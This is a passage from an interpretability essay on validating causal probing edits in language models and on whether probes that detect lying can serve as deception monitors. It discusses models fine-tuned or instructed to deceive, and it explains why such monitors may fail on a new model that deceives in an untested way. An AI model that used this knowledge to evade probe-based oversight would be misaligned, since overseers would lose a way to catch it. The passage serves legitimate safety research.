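| Answers stay the same | The model doesn't use the information | Show that some other edit at the same place does change the answers |
| Answers stay the same | The edit left some of the information behind | Train a new probe on the edited activations |
| Answers stay the same | Another part of the model makes up for the loss | Edit that part too |
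| Answers change | The edit damages the model in general | Check fluency, unrelated tasks and random directions of the same size |
| Answers change | The model uses a trace of the topic or style | Use questions where that trace would favour the true answer |
| Answers change | The model uses a representation of dishonesty | Repeat the test with new adapters and other kinds of lies |

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) proposes two measures of whether an edit worked as intended. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit changed the target property, and selectivity is how little it changed other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) Both of the paper's measures rely on validation probes, which the researchers train separately from the probe that guides the edit.

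Suppose the edit should remove a property with two values, such as singular and plural. A validation probe should then give each value a probability of 0.5. If it still gives the original value 0.8, the completeness is

1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4

A validation probe measures selectivity by reading a property that the edit should not have changed. Selectivity is 1 if the probe's output stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as possible.

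In BERT's last layer, two methods for removing the grammatical number of a sentence's subject had a completeness of only about 0.3 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method that switched the number between singular and plural scored 1.00 and 0.72. Some of the gap in completeness may arise because the validation probes were not trained on activations without grammatical number.

Linear edits were also less reliable than nonlinear ones in the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, and Zolfaghari's steering was a linear edit at layers 1 to 3 in every model except Pythia. Results from BERT may not hold for much larger models. Researchers could check this, since *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has applied the same two measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

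### When the answers stay the same

Jayabahu gives an example of incomplete removal. Projecting out a truth direction left a model's behaviour in the game with allies and rivals unchanged, but a new probe could still read the true bit from the edited activations with an AUC of 1.000. The model could have been using other directions that carried the same information, so the unchanged behaviour doesn't show that it didn't use the bit. Removing up to eight directions never erased the bit completely, and Jayabahu therefore treats the unchanged behaviour as uninterpretable.

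Even after complete removal, later layers may compensate, as other brain areas seem to have done when researchers silenced LIP. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a language model with 7 billion weights. When they replaced the output of one attention layer while the model was recalling facts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, partly compensating for the change.

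Ahmad and colleagues argue that this isn't a response to damage. In four models judging statements as true or false, they found neurons that constantly counteract the main signal, in proportion to its strength. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the model's preference for the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3, for a total of 7. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the preference drops by only 7. That drop understates the first neuron's contribution of 10, even though nothing has replaced it.

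Steering, which adds a direction instead of removing it, avoids some of these problems. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent their assistant character, reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the associated behaviour, because the model can get the same information from other tokens. Adding a signal works even when other copies exist, but it shows only that the model can respond to the signal, not that it relies on it in ordinary use.

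### When the answers change

A large enough edit will disrupt almost any model. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 directions from BERT to erase information about a finer set of 45 parts of speech, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions lowered it to 56.5%, so nearly half of the drop could have come from the size of the edit alone.

*Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of models that control movement, compares each edit with 20 random directions of the same size. It also tests a direction that should affect the movement, to confirm that an edit at that point in the model can have an effect. Another check, from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), is to divide an edit's effect on its target by its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 suggests that the edit caused general damage.

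Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used several such checks in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They looked for a direction that leads a model to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and projected it out at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that the model replaced with wrong ones fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points.

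General damage would more likely make a model lose correct answers than keep them, which supports their interpretation. They also removed a weaker direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B and saw no clear change. That control is less convincing because it doesn't show what an arbitrary edit would do to the 7B model. Random directions there would have been a better comparison.

Their work also shows why fluency should be compared with a baseline run in the same software. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B in the software needed for ablation, about 13% of the conversations got stuck in repetitive loops, with or without the direction removed. If they had compared the ablated model with one running in ordinary software, they could have wrongly blamed the ablation for the loops.

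An effect can be specific and still have nothing to do with deception. The shift in Minder and colleagues' cake model may be only a bias towards words about baking. Similarly, Zolfaghari's direction could just make answers less likely to open with "no". The steered model would then wrongly say "yes" more often when asked "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?", and would seem dishonest. The same bias would make it more truthful on questions where the right answer is "yes".

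Jayabahu's steering results have this ambiguity. In some tests, steering in one direction made answers more truthful when the secret bit was 1 and less truthful when it was 0. This could mean the direction affects how the model uses the truth, or that it only pushes the model towards one answer.

### When a correlation is enough

A safety team might object that a probe may be a useful monitor even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects, as long as the probe's score reliably goes up when the model deceives someone. Smoke doesn't cause fires, but smoke detectors are useful because fires usually produce smoke.

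This is right if the monitor will face cases like those people have tested it on. A company that runs two known adapters could use Zolfaghari's probe to detect when a server has loaded the wrong one, and a fingerprint would be ideal for that. A probe that has caught the relevant kind of deception in many independently trained models could also be a good monitor, even if none of those models used the signal it detects.

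A strong causal effect isn't a good reason to choose a direction as a monitor, either. Jayabahu compared two probe directions at layer 32 of a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals. The probe trained on both allies and rivals predicted the true bit better than the probe trained only on allies, but steering along its direction had a smaller effect. On trials where the bit was 1, steering along that direction moved the share of truthful answers between 0.37 and 0.52, while steering along the allies-only direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93.

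The objection fails for a model whose training history is unknown, because there is no evidence that the correlation holds for it. Zolfaghari's probe may be detecting the difference between two particular adapters, and a new model contains neither of them. The fingerprint that fine-tuning left in the new model may be nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, so an honest new model and a deceptive one could get much the same score. A model that learned to deceive during its original training might have no fine-tuning fingerprint at all.

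Testing the monitor on the new model requires known examples of that model's lies, and Jayabahu points out that nobody may have any if the model has not yet been caught. Testing on honest behaviour isn't a substitute. In Jayabahu's prompt experiments, two probes that were both perfect on allies had AUCs of 0.986 and 0.080 on the same conversations with rivals.

Causal evidence that several models with different training histories all depend on the same signal to deceive would be some reason to expect that signal in a new model. A signal that accompanied wrong answers in a single pair of model variants gives no such reason. Even a signal that many models depend on might be missing from a model that deceives in some other way.
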